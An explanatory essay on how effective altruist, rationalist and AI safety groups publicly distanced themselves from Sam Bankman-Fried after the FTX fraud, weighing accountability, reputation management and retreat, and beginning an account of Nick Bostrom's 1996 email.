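# How the AI safety community distances itself from discrediting figures

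## The movements, the FTX collapse and three ways to read a disavowal

The effective altruism, rationalist and AI safety communities overlap. Their members aim, respectively, to do good through careful reasoning, to think more clearly, and to prevent disasters from advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2022 and 2026, several people with ties to these communities became notorious, one for running a multibillion-dollar fraud, one for having written a racist email, and others for violence or charges of violence. Each time, organisations in these communities had to explain publicly how they were connected to that person.

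"Distancing" means any act or statement that separates a group from a person, ranging from condemnation to quietly dropping a label. A "disavowal" is one form of distancing, an explicit statement that a person or an act does not represent the group.

### The three communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It began around 2009 in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early members gave mostly to global health, such as nets that protect children from malaria. Many effective altruists later took up farm animal welfare and threats to human survival, including engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control.

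The case for working on threats to human survival rests on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. Extinction would kill everyone now living and prevent all later generations from existing, so even a very small cut in its probability has an enormous expected value. Critics and many effective altruists doubt that anyone can estimate such small probabilities well enough to act on the calculation.

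The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and around related blogs and groups. Rationalists try to reason better, mainly by spotting their own biases and treating beliefs as probabilities that should change with evidence. Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for years before he started the forum, and the subject has remained one of its main topics. In the San Francisco Bay Area the rationalists are also a social scene, with shared houses, meetups and workshops, so people can belong through friendship without posting on the forum.

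The AI safety community includes the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent harm from advanced AI. Many are effective altruists or rationalists. Many others are academics, officials or company engineers who came to the subject in other ways, and some of them want no association with either movement.

Money connects the three. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of EA causes, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Moskovitz joined it. The reporter describes both men as well-known EA investors and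 counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among EA's followers, a description Amodei does not accept.

Nobody can speak for these networks. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA's conferences and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, but it does not govern the movement. In 2022 it was legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, that also housed other EA projects. None of these bodies keeps a membership list or can expel anyone from the movement. Formal authority is mostly limited to CEA refusing somebody a place at a conference, a moderator banning an account, or a funder turning down an application.

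Membership is therefore a matter of degree. A person may use the name, work for one of the organisations, give or receive money, be publicly praised by leading figures, or believe the same things, and any of these ties can exist without the others. Someone who says "He was never one of us" can be right that the person never worked for the organisations, but wrong if the statement is also meant to deny financial ties.

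### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried had all of these ties. In 2012, while he was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacAskill told him over lunch about "earning to give", the idea of taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried went to work for Jane Street, a trading firm, and gave away a large part of his pay. In 2017 he briefly worked at CEA. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, one of the projects under EV, held him up as an example.

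That same year he founded Alameda Research, a trading firm that, as Exame explains in *Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026), bought cryptocurrencies where prices were low and sold them where they were high. In 2019 he opened FTX, an exchange that charged customers a fee to trade. By January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion.

Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning further than most effective altruists would. According to Exame's profile, he said in a 2022 interview that he would accept a coin toss that might end the world, so long as winning did twice as much good, and would keep tossing. If each toss has a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, each toss raises the expected value by 2 per cent. After ten tosses the expected value is up by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything survives is roughly one in 840. Someone who considers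 only expected value would keep tossing even as ruin became almost certain.

In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term risks, with MacAskill as an adviser. By September it had committed about $160 million, so when the exchange failed, many researchers and small charities in AI safety had FTX money in their budgets or were counting on it.

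Bankman-Fried's largest bet on AI was his investment in Anthropic. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reports that he paid $500 million for a 13.5 per cent stake in late 2021. Mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Amodei, who shared his worries about powerful AI. Bankman-Fried has since said that ideology lay behind several of his investments, including Anthropic, according to newmoney's *Σαμ Μπάνκμαν Φριντ*, a Greek account of an interview he gave from prison. FTX was therefore tied to the AI safety world through a stake in one of the field's most important companies as well as through charity, and he held that stake partly because he agreed with the field.

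Bankman-Fried's wealth depended on FTX customers' deposits. He assured customers that FTX would keep their funds safe and use them only for their trading on the exchange, then moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. He spent it on property, political donations and investments and falsified records to hide the transfers, as the Associated Press reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, which exposed an $8 billion gap in their accounts, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

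On 2 November 2023 a Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. On 28 March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan found that he had repeatedly lied under oath. Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously* reports that Kaplan also said Bankman-Fried had known his actions were wrong and had misjudged the odds of getting caught. No court had to decide whether Bankman-Fried learned to take such gambles from effective altruism or would have taken them anyway, and much of the later argument about distancing depends on the answer.

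Bankman-Fried still denies fraud. He argues that FTX was a sound business caught in a run, and that its assets would have covered everyone had he been given time to sell them. His best evidence is FTX's stake in Anthropic, which the bankruptcy administrators sold in 2024, in two parts, for about $1.34 billion. Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder* cites a Financial Times calculation that the same stake, though diluted to around 2.5 per cent by later funding rounds, would be worth about $37 billion if Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion. The sale helped to repay FTX's customers, most of whom had recovered all or nearly all of their claims by March 2026. However, the administrators valued those claims in dollars at the date of the collapse, so customers got no share of what their money had gone on to earn.

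The courts have found the argument irrelevant. On 12 June 2026 three judges of the federal appeals court in New York unanimously upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. In their view the fraud was complete once the money reached Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). They relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to leave the victim worse off. Kaplan had separately rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried filed without a lawyer in February.

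In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (The Block, 2026), he argues that the trial judge let prosecutors suggest large customer losses while barring evidence of repayment, and that an $11 billion forfeiture violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The Block reported in September that the justices would probably decide before the end of the year whether to hear the case. As of early December 2026, he is in a federal prison at Lompoc, California, and Dagens PS gives December 2044 as his expected release date.

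Bankman-Fried's defence is that the bet paid off, the customers got their dollars back, and therefore little harm was done. This matters outside the courtroom because a movement that judges actions largely by their results had to respond to that argument. Its leaders said within days of the collapse that fraud was against their principles.

### The other cases

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide readership, apologised for a racist email he had sent in the 1990s. The Zizians, a small, violent group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had once moved in Bay Area rationalist circles, became national news in January 2025 after a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont. In 2026 prosecutors charged a man with firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

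### Accountability, reputation management or retreat

A disavowal may be true. If a stranger commits a crime and mentions a movement's ideas, its members can fairly say they never met him. The first step in each case is to establish whether the person identified with the movement, worked in it, exchanged money with it, was praised by it or shared its ideas. If any of these ties existed, there are three competing ways to read the disavowal.

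The wording of a disavowal rarely helps to choose between the three readings. People might write "What he did was wrong and he does not represent us" to admit fault, to protect their reputation, or to discourage scrutiny of their beliefs. The evidence has to come from what they did before and after the scandal.

Accountability means establishing what one's own side did, saying so publicly, accepting some loss and changing practice. If this reading is right, the group's leaders will have disclosed their own part. After FTX, that would include who vouched for Bankman-Fried, who heard warnings about him, and how much of his money each organisation took. Returning a grant that a bankruptcy court could have seized anyway is weak evidence of accountability, while voluntarily giving up a post or publishing an embarrassing finding is much stronger. Useful evidence of changed practice is a rule that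 would have caught the last case, together with some sign that people now apply it. A group with little to answer for can also pass this test if somebody independent investigated and published the findings.

Critics who see a disavowal as reputation management allege that members protect the group's good name by redefining who belongs, so that the offender turns out never to have been a real member. Philosophers call this the "no true Scotsman" move. The charge has force if a criterion for belonging appears only after the scandal, especially if the same people gladly claimed the offender while he was rich and admired. If they had put the criterion in writing years earlier, they did not invent it to get rid of him, though they may never have acted on it. A criterion adopted after the scandal may also be an honest lesson, in which case the people who adopted it should keep applying it even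 when they lose a donor or a friend as a result.

Retreat is the suspicion that people still hold the ideas they shared with the offender but have stopped explaining them because the ideas have become embarrassing. If so, they will fund the same projects, take the same jobs and worry about the same dangers, but their reasons will disappear from their websites and interviews. Someone who had changed their mind would also change what they fund. Silence alone is weak evidence of retreat, since lawyers routinely advise it during litigation, and a person may drop a label because it never fitted well.

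Bankman-Fried himself still talks about the ideas. In a 2026 telephone interview from prison, he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at about 25 per cent, as Mint reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity*. His crime has no bearing on whether that estimate is any good, but it makes the estimate more awkward for respectable people to repeat. The retreat reading assumes that people feel this pressure.

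More than one reading can be correct at once. CEA, a forum moderator and a wealthy donor may respond to the same event for different reasons. A single organisation can also have mixed motives, commissioning an inquiry to be accountable and then withholding the findings to protect its reputation.

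## Declaring that Bankman-Fried broke the movement's principles

Effective altruists began publicly condemning fraud before FTX had filed for bankruptcy. CEA, the Future Fund's staff and three well-known individuals issued statements between the night of 10 November 2022 and the end of 12 November. Most argued that effective altruism requires honesty, so anyone who defrauded FTX's customers was acting against it. This argument is convincing to the extent that effective altruists had openly held that principle before FTX collapsed, but much less so if Bankman-Fried reached his decisions by reasoning that the movement had taught him.

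### Three days in November

In *We must be very clear* (evhub, 2022), posted on the EA Forum late on 10 November, Evan Hubinger called fraud in the service of effective altruism "basically unacceptable". He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He hedged about the facts, since nobody outside FTX yet knew what had happened, but thought effective altruists should say this whatever the facts turned out to be. If there had been fraud, he wrote, people who had "unknowingly benefitted" from it, including himself, had a duty to condemn it. He also asked readers not to focus on individuals, which set aside the question of who had vouched for Bankman-Fried.

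Hubinger describes himself as about as hardcore a total utilitarian as a person can be, meaning that he judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. He therefore argued against fraud from its consequences. He wrote that people run on "corrupted hardware" and are very good at persuading themselves that money or power for them is good for everyone, so anyone who sees a case for cheating that others don't should suspect their own judgement. He also argued that people who credibly commit to never cheating win others' trust and cooperation. In this case, he added, the damage to customers, employees and the movement would probably outweigh everything FTX had given away.

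By the next day the Future Fund's team had resigned. Five signatories, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, wrote that they had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy and integrity of the business that had paid for their grants. They condemned deception by FTX's leaders "to the extent that" it had occurred, and apologised to the many people who would probably never receive the grants they had been promised. They appealed to ordinary honesty and did not mention effective altruism, nor did they explain what they had done to check where the money came from before giving it away.

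Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, waited for the Future Fund staff to speak before posting in *My reaction to FTX* (Wiblin, 2022) that he was appalled. He made his accusation conditional on media reports being "at all accurate". He appealed to a standard far wider than the movement's own, arguing that no plausible ethics lets someone lose money trading and then gamble with other people's money to win it back. He conceded that "we" had been too quick to trust people who had not earned it, but he did not mention that he had interviewed Bankman-Fried on his podcast. Six days later 80,000 Hours put a note above the interview transcript, acknowledging that it had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example and adding, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

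MacAskill, who had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give, posted a Twitter thread on 11 November and copied it to the EA Forum the next day. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill (2022) thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to rescue Alameda, and promised to apologise if new information cleared them. If they had committed fraud, he wrote, "they entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", which he said included integrity, honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints.

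MacAskill wrote more about himself than any of the others did. He had resigned from an unpaid advisory post at the FTX Future Fund. He wrote that he was furious with Bankman-Fried and hated himself for having believed him. Some of FTX's goodwill came from ideas that MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and he said he would be ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud". He admitted that he had probably been wrong to think it speculative to worry about people misusing effective altruism's ideas. He did not describe his dealings with Bankman-Fried over the previous ten years, or what he had told other people about him.

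Milan Griffes replied to MacAskill's statement on the forum within an hour and a half, saying that MacAskill was entitled to feel betrayed but that someone in his position should explain his role. Griffes asked whether MacAskill had been Bankman-Fried's mentor, what checks he had made before joining the Future Fund, and whether he had known of a 2018 dispute over Bankman-Fried's leadership of Alameda. When the page was archived, the comment had 267 votes, nearly as many as the statement's 289. Others thought the questions unfair, because professional investors with large sums at stake had missed the fraud too. A third group pointed out that investors had studied FTX's business, whereas MacAskill and the fund's staff knew Bankman-Fried and his circle personally and were better placed to judge his character. An effective altruist who later wrote *I'm less approving of the EA community now*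 saw the thread as an attempt to minimise the event and keep a distance from it, but thought that the community as a whole had mostly reacted very well.

On 12 November 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published *Statement on recent events*, a few short paragraphs signed by "Max". He wrote that if FTX's executives had lied to customers or defrauded them, "they were not acting in accordance with the principles of effective altruism". He added that the alleged conduct had "no place within our community" and that effective altruism was "not about a single individual". He expressed sympathy for the customers and described the staff as saddened and angry. He did not mention that Bankman-Fried had worked at CEA in 2017.

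All of these writers hedged about the facts, rightly, since no prosecutor had yet brought charges. The hedges also made the statements easier to write, because someone who writes "if they lied, they broke our principles" does not yet have to explain how a liar became the movement's most celebrated donor.

Such declarations are easy to make, as several people pointed out in the comments on Hubinger's post. One of them, Devin Kalish, proposed a harder test, asking whether the movement would refuse Bankman-Fried's money if he turned out to be a fraud and then made a few billion dollars some other way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did more than make a statement. His organisation, ARC, had received $1.25 million from the FTX foundation. He wrote on 15 November that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and ARC returned it to the bankruptcy estate a year later.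 He acknowledged that the decision was easy for ARC, which had spent little of the grant and had other donors willing to fill the gap.

Moskovitz, the movement's biggest remaining donor, was blunter than any of them. Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* quotes his tweet that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or supplied "a convenient rationalization" for it, and that "Either is bad." Pointing to a published rule against fraud does not answer him, because a person can break a movement's rules while using its other ideas as an excuse.

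Moskovitz's two options leave out fear of exposure. Traders who had never heard of effective altruism have hidden losses with other people's money for that reason, and Bankman-Fried may have done the same.

### No true Scotsman

Critics of the appeal to principle usually call it a "no true Scotsman" move, a name that comes from the British philosopher Antony Flew. In his *Thinking about Thinking* (1975), a Scottish chauvinist reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, in the south of England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday, he reads in the same paper about something even worse done by a Mr Angus MacSporran of Aberdeen. Flew writes that this counterexample ought to make him withdraw his claim, or at least limit it to most Scots, but he instead announces that no *true* Scotsman would do it.

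Adding a word like "true" protects a claim from counterexamples by removing its factual content. Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* gives the example of swans. "All swans are white" is false, but it is a claim about birds. If the speaker refuses to count any black bird as a true swan, "All true swans are white" cannot be false, but it tells the listener only how the speaker uses a word.

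A group may still have standards for membership, and it is not a fallacy to point out that someone fails to meet them. Palomar College's teaching page *No True Scotsman* gives the example of a person who worships Vishnu, who is not an atheist even if he calls himself one. The page contrasts this with the Republican Party. Anyone who registers as a Republican is one, so a critic who claims that no true Republican would raise taxes has made up a condition that the party does not impose. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew’s No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, adds that the No True Scotsman move may be harmless when people are openly discussing how to define or classify something.

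A group that excludes an embarrassing member should therefore have published its criterion before the trouble began, have reasons for it unrelated to the scandal, and hold other people to it, including friends and donors.

The November statements mostly avoid the fallacy, because a person can break a group's principles and still belong to it, as a Catholic who steals is still a Catholic. When MacAskill wrote that FTX's leaders had "abandoned" the community's principles, he implied that they had once held them. CEA's wording was also about conduct, except for the phrase "no place within our community," which could be read as a promise to exclude fraudsters or as a suggestion that they never really belonged.

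Other effective altruists went further and denied that Bankman-Fried was one. On the EA Forum, a commenter who was sorry that people had given up the label suggested they reply that effective altruism means giving your money away to help as many people as possible, and that Bankman-Fried, who lied and committed fraud, did not practise it and only claimed to be an effective altruist. The commenter compared him to someone who says he is vegan but eats meat, and argued that people should point out that such a person is mislabelling himself, which does not discredit veganism.

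Another member found the comparison too kind because Bankman-Fried was so prominent. The member said he was more like the world's most famous vegan advocate, if that person turned out to own a large meat-packing plant. The same member thought the intellectual foundations of effective altruism significantly overlapped with Bankman-Fried's, and that effective altruists often treat following ordinary moral rules as a strategy they could abandon. The first commenter accepted the point about his prominence and revised the claim, saying that the young Bankman-Fried had definitely been an effective altruist but was a different Sam from the one who committed the fraud.

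The revision fits the evidence better but drops most of the original argument. If Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist when he chose his career and started Alameda, people can reasonably ask what happened to him inside the movement. The vegan comparison is also weak, because being a vegan means keeping to one practice, whereas being an effective altruist means pursuing an aim with a certain way of reasoning, and someone can do that and still steal.

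Bankman-Fried was a vegan. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he recalled trying and failing for six months to give up meat. Then one evening, while he was eating tofu, someone asked whether he was a vegetarian. He said yes, although he had eaten a burger for lunch, and he had not eaten meat since.

### What effective altruists had already written

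The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published a rule against dishonesty in March 2017, more than five years before the collapse. In *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*, MacAskill (2017) explained that most social movements fail and that effective altruists should work early to avoid the usual causes. The section on integrity includes the promise that "we strive to be honest and trustworthy" and a commitment to follow the rules of good conduct that let communities thrive. A commenter copied this passage beneath Hubinger's post within an hour.

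MacAskill linked to the 2017 principles in his thread, along with passages from two books. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord tells readers who fear human extinction never to give up their integrity for the cause, because one person who did so could stain all of it. In his own *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before FTX failed, MacAskill warns that naive calculations that justify doing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice. He had also written an academic chapter, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, because he thought people could not usefully debate effective altruism until they agreed on what it was.

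Effective altruists therefore did not invent the rule to get rid of Bankman-Fried, and they had good reasons for it unrelated to him. There is much less evidence that they applied it. In 2017 MacAskill admitted that the movement had very few ways to deal with people who represented it harmfully, and that the only response was action by the community at large, which was slow and unpleasant and could easily be unfair. CEA set up an advisory panel alongside the new principles to consider possible serious breaches. Yet as Bankman-Fried grew rich, the movement's organisations praised him and took his money, although some effective altruists had doubted his business ethics since 2018.

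In its integrity principle, CEA justified honesty by saying that trust and accurate information are "essential to doing good", which makes honesty a means to an end. In his thread MacAskill wrote of respect for moral constraints, which sounds firmer. Someone who is honest only because honesty does good has a reason to lie once he is convinced that a particular lie would do more good. In the principle's last sentence, CEA also asks members to recognise that "our actions reflect on" effective altruism. The text that later proved Bankman-Fried had broken the rules therefore also committed the movement to accepting that his conduct reflected on it.

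One effective altruist doubted that the movement had ever believed in the rule against fraud as firmly as its leaders now claimed. Replying to another group's unequivocal condemnation of fraud at FTX, this member recalled discussing with prominent effective altruists whether one may lie to Nazi officials to protect people in hiding, and when to cooperate with corrupt governments. Nobody in those conversations had held that a legal category like fraud is always wrong, and the member said that hearing it now felt like gaslighting. They considered the central acts at FTX very bad and were content to condemn those. The objection is partly a quibble, since nobody would mistake Bankman-Fried's conduct for lying to protect refugees. But a community that prides itself on finding exceptions to moral rules can't expect outsiders to believe right away that it has a rule without exceptions.

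The most revealing text that MacAskill cited was published two months before the collapse. *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022) argued that the movement's central idea is itself a source of danger. Holden Karnofsky was one of CEA's funders and happy to call himself an effective altruist. He had once thought that critics should leave "do the most good possible" alone and concentrate on the community's behaviour, but he had changed his mind. He wrote that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible plan unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists are trying to maximise "the good", which they cannot define or measure and which they disagree about.

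Karnofsky thought it unclear whether a utilitarian should keep a promise when breaking it would free him to do something better, or tell the truth when a misleading argument would raise more money for the best charities. If 80 per cent of utilitarian effective altruists decided that their theory supported integrity and 20 per cent decided that it did not, he argued, the community would be noticeably dishonest by normal standards, and the dishonest fifth might make honesty less worthwhile for everyone else. He mostly agreed with the usual reply, that a maximiser who reasons correctly will see the value of being trustworthy, but doubted that anyone could make the case compelling enough for everyone to accept it.

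Karnofsky believed that effective altruists had unusually high integrity in practice because most of them were reasonable people who did not take their ideas to the limit. In his view they behaved well more "despite utilitarianism than because of it". In Flew's terms this is the modest kind of claim, about most members, so one fraudster does not refute it. But it weakens MacAskill's use of the essay. He cited it to show that effective altruists had warned against this sort of conduct. They had, but Karnofsky's warning was that the movement's core ideas tempt people towards it, and that only members' good sense held them back.

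Some effective altruists disagreed with Karnofsky's account at the time. Two weeks later, Manheim (2022) replied in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal* that effective altruism does not require maximising, but that the community had drifted a long way towards it and this was already doing substantial damage. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought too much moderation was the greater danger. The commenter argued that effective altruists want their friends to like them and want to live normal lives, which mostly pushes them towards moderation, and that their uncertainty about what is good already gives them a reason to hedge. After FTX failed, Karnofsky wrote that he would leave most of the essay unchanged but make the part about avoiding the pitfalls less reassuring.

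### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried had little of the moderation that Karnofsky was relying on. Cowen interviewed him on 6 January 2022, when FTX was near its peak value, and asked whether he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who cares only about total happiness. He said he was. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society, and Bankman-Fried replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Risk-neutral people care only about a gamble's average outcome, so they are indifferent between a sure gain of one and an even chance of two or nothing.

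Cowen then asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said the two Earths would have to be entirely separate, since humanity might otherwise have settled the second one anyway, and that in real life he would want to know how anyone could be sure of the terms. But he accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical.

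Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent but leaves only a 51 per cent chance of survival. If the world is worth 1 at the start, repeated play gives these results:

| Rounds | Earths, if he wins every time | Chance that anything survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

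All of the expected value comes from the one case in which he wins every toss, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. Cowen asked whether this did not "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence", a reference to an old puzzle about a coin game that has an infinite expected payout but that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

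His acceptance depends almost entirely on strict risk neutrality. To accept a single round, a player must value two Earths at least 1.96 times as much as one, because 1 ÷ 0.51 is about 1.96. Someone who values the second Earth even 5 per cent less than the first should refuse, since 0.51 × 1.95 is slightly less than 1.

Effective altruists partly shared the premise behind the bet. They use expected value to choose between charities, and it is the main reason for working on unlikely catastrophes. Many also believed that a donor should take more financial risk than an ordinary investor, because a second million adds much less to its owner's happiness than the first but helps the world's poor nearly as much. That reasoning holds for gifts that are small next to the problem they address, but not for a bet that stakes the whole world. Few effective altruists would have accepted Cowen's game, though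 many would have had trouble explaining why. When a forum member asked whether Bankman-Fried's answer was in line with effective altruism, one person replied that it seemed much too reckless, but that every alternative they could think of also led to a strange conclusion.

The same questioner asked for an ethical system in which a person may play Cowen's game for ever but may not risk 80 per cent of FTX's deposits on a 75 per cent chance of doubling them for charity. No system based on expected value alone fits, because the deposit gamble has an expected return of 1.5 for every 1 staked, against 1.02 in the game, and nobody's existence depends on it. A side constraint, meaning a limit on what a person may do even for a good result, rules the gamble out. The deposits belonged to customers who had not agreed to the bet and who, as Wiblin wrote, could lose their savings but had nothing to gain.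 Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen involves no lying or theft, so it is evidence only of extreme risk-taking. To gamble the deposits, he also had to drop the constraint against using other people's money without their consent.

A naive consequentialist calculates the best result directly and gives no weight to rules, trust or the chance that he has made a mistake. Few if any philosophers defend this approach. One of Hubinger's readers quoted an online textbook on utilitarianism that reports no known defender of the view that people should decide everything by calculation. Utilitarians usually advise following reliable rules, because calculations go wrong and trust is valuable. Hubinger defended the ban on fraud in the same way.

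Another reader wrote that the arguments for committing oneself to honesty were strong but surely not infinitely strong, and that "A few billion is quite a lot." Lukas Gloor replied that they do not need to be infinitely strong, because a person does better over all the situations they expect to face by being someone who never cheats. Others observed that Bankman-Fried had destroyed billions in future donations by trying to save Alameda. These are good replies, and a careful utilitarian should accept them, but they still make the ban on cheating depend on an estimate of how likely a cheat is to fail. Someone willing to bet the Earth at 51 per cent may well trust their own estimate over everyone else's. Treating the ban as a side constraint removes the need for an estimate.

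### Extreme effective altruist or ordinary fraudster

Critics outside the movement see little need to separate Bankman-Fried from its principles. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once disagreed with effective altruism's harshest critics and has since become one of them, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that EA "produced" Bankman-Fried. Torres emphasizes the career advice of MacAskill, who had defended earning to give in an academic paper, even at what he called "immoral organizations", such as Wall Street firms and petrochemical companies. Torres thinks this amounts to telling young people to forget their moral integrity and look only at the overall consequences.

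Torres is right that the advice asks people to set aside the common moral intuition that one should not take part in harmful work. But MacAskill's argument depended on replaceability, the idea that if you turn down a job at a harmful company, somebody else will take it and the harm will happen anyway. That does not justify Bankman-Fried's fraud, because nobody else was waiting to move FTX's deposits to Alameda if he had declined. A careless reader might miss this, though, and remember only the idea that good results excuse bad work.

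Ryan Carey, an effective altruist himself, made a more detailed case in *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, which he largely drafted in February 2023. He describes a dangerous set of ideas that he calls "risky beneficentrism": a high appetite for risk, a focus on the scale of benefits, willingness to act alone, permission to break social norms for the greater good, and neglect of indirect effects. He thinks Bankman-Fried showed all of them, and reports that about a decade earlier Bankman-Fried had argued on Felicifia, a utilitarian web forum, that stealing was not wrong in principle. Carey thinks Bankman-Fried's professed ideology is best understood as "an extremist variant of EA".

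Carey agrees with the November statements that FTX's founders were not correctly following the movement's values, but he thinks this settles less than the movement's leaders hoped. Outsiders would have been wary of the gambling, the loose governance and the move to the Bahamas, while effective altruists saw a bold altruist ignoring convention. The people best placed to worry were less suspicious because they shared Bankman-Fried's ideas. Carey notes that the movement's documents had tried to discourage risky beneficentrism, but wonders whether promoting effective altruism leads to a good deal of it anyway.

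Another member replied to his post that effective altruists were mostly victims, like someone who lends out a car that is then used as a getaway vehicle, and that their main failing was poor judgement of character. The member thought people had been too ready to believe Bankman-Fried's account of his own motives, since a story in which he stole for the greater good flatters him. Without effective altruism, the member argued, he would still have gone into finance, started a crypto exchange and covered his losses with customers' money, because plenty of people commit fraud with a much flimsier excuse. The member added that his involvement in the movement might even have made fraud less likely.

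A former Alameda employee who had clashed badly with Bankman-Fried gives some support to Carey's diagnosis. In a comment on the Beckstead and colleagues letter, the ex-employee described a man who believed that rules did not apply to him and was inclined to think the ends justified the means. But the ex-employee did not think these flaws came from effective altruism. To the ex-employee, Bankman-Fried had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, and may have seen doing good as a way to get power. The ex-employee advised readers to put hardly any weight on this impression. Someone else in the discussion concluded that if Bankman-Fried never felt he was contradicting the movement's principles, those principles may be dangerous even when they sound reasonable.

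Part of Carey's answer to the getaway-car argument was that effective altruists are over-represented among history's worst frauds by a factor of roughly 100,000. He reasoned that there are about 10,000 of them among some 10 billion people, and that they account for about one in ten of those frauds. This proves very little. It rests on a single case that Carey was discussing only because it had happened, and it compares effective altruists with everyone, when the sensible comparison is with ambitious founders of crypto exchanges, a much smaller and less law-abiding group.

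His other evidence is better. Bankman-Fried chose to earn to give after talking to leading effective altruists. Effective altruists supplied most of Alameda's early money and staff and at least one or two of FTX's other leaders, and his plan to give his fortune away was a large part of his public image. None of this depends on what Bankman-Fried privately believed. Even if he had been a cynic from the start, Alameda would have had trouble getting started without people who trusted him because they thought he was a fellow effective altruist.

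## Condemning Bostrom's email in the community's name

Two months after FTX failed, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published another condemnation. This one did not need the qualifier "if he did it", because Nick Bostrom had posted the offending email on his own website. Bostrom did not work for CEA, but he had supplied some of effective altruism's central ideas, and his Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford shared an office building with CEA. CEA based its condemnation of his words on a belief that it attributed to the whole movement. Effective altruists then argued about whether they held that belief and who was entitled to speak for them.

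### What Bostrom wrote and what he took back

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old student in London who posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped to improve human beings radically through technology. During a discussion of offensive ways of talking, he wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style, and that the more repugnant a statement sounded the better, so long as it was logically correct. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, reprinted much of the email in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* (2023).

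Bostrom's example was the sentence that Black people are more stupid than white people, which he said he liked and thought was true. He explained that he meant they have a lower average IQ, that he might be wrong about the facts, and that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He predicted that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and he wrote out what they would hear, using a racial slur. He concluded that speaking this way might suit the mailing list but would be less effective with outsiders and could cause him "some personal damage".

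Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, came across the email in 2022. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the list's archive and decided to publish the email himself first. He reproduced the text, including the slur, in *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, and wrote that he rejected it utterly and that it did not represent his views "then or now". He said he had also apologised within 24 hours in 1996. A member of the EA Forum later posted what seemed to be that first apology, and another member thought it embarrassing that Bostrom considered it an apology.
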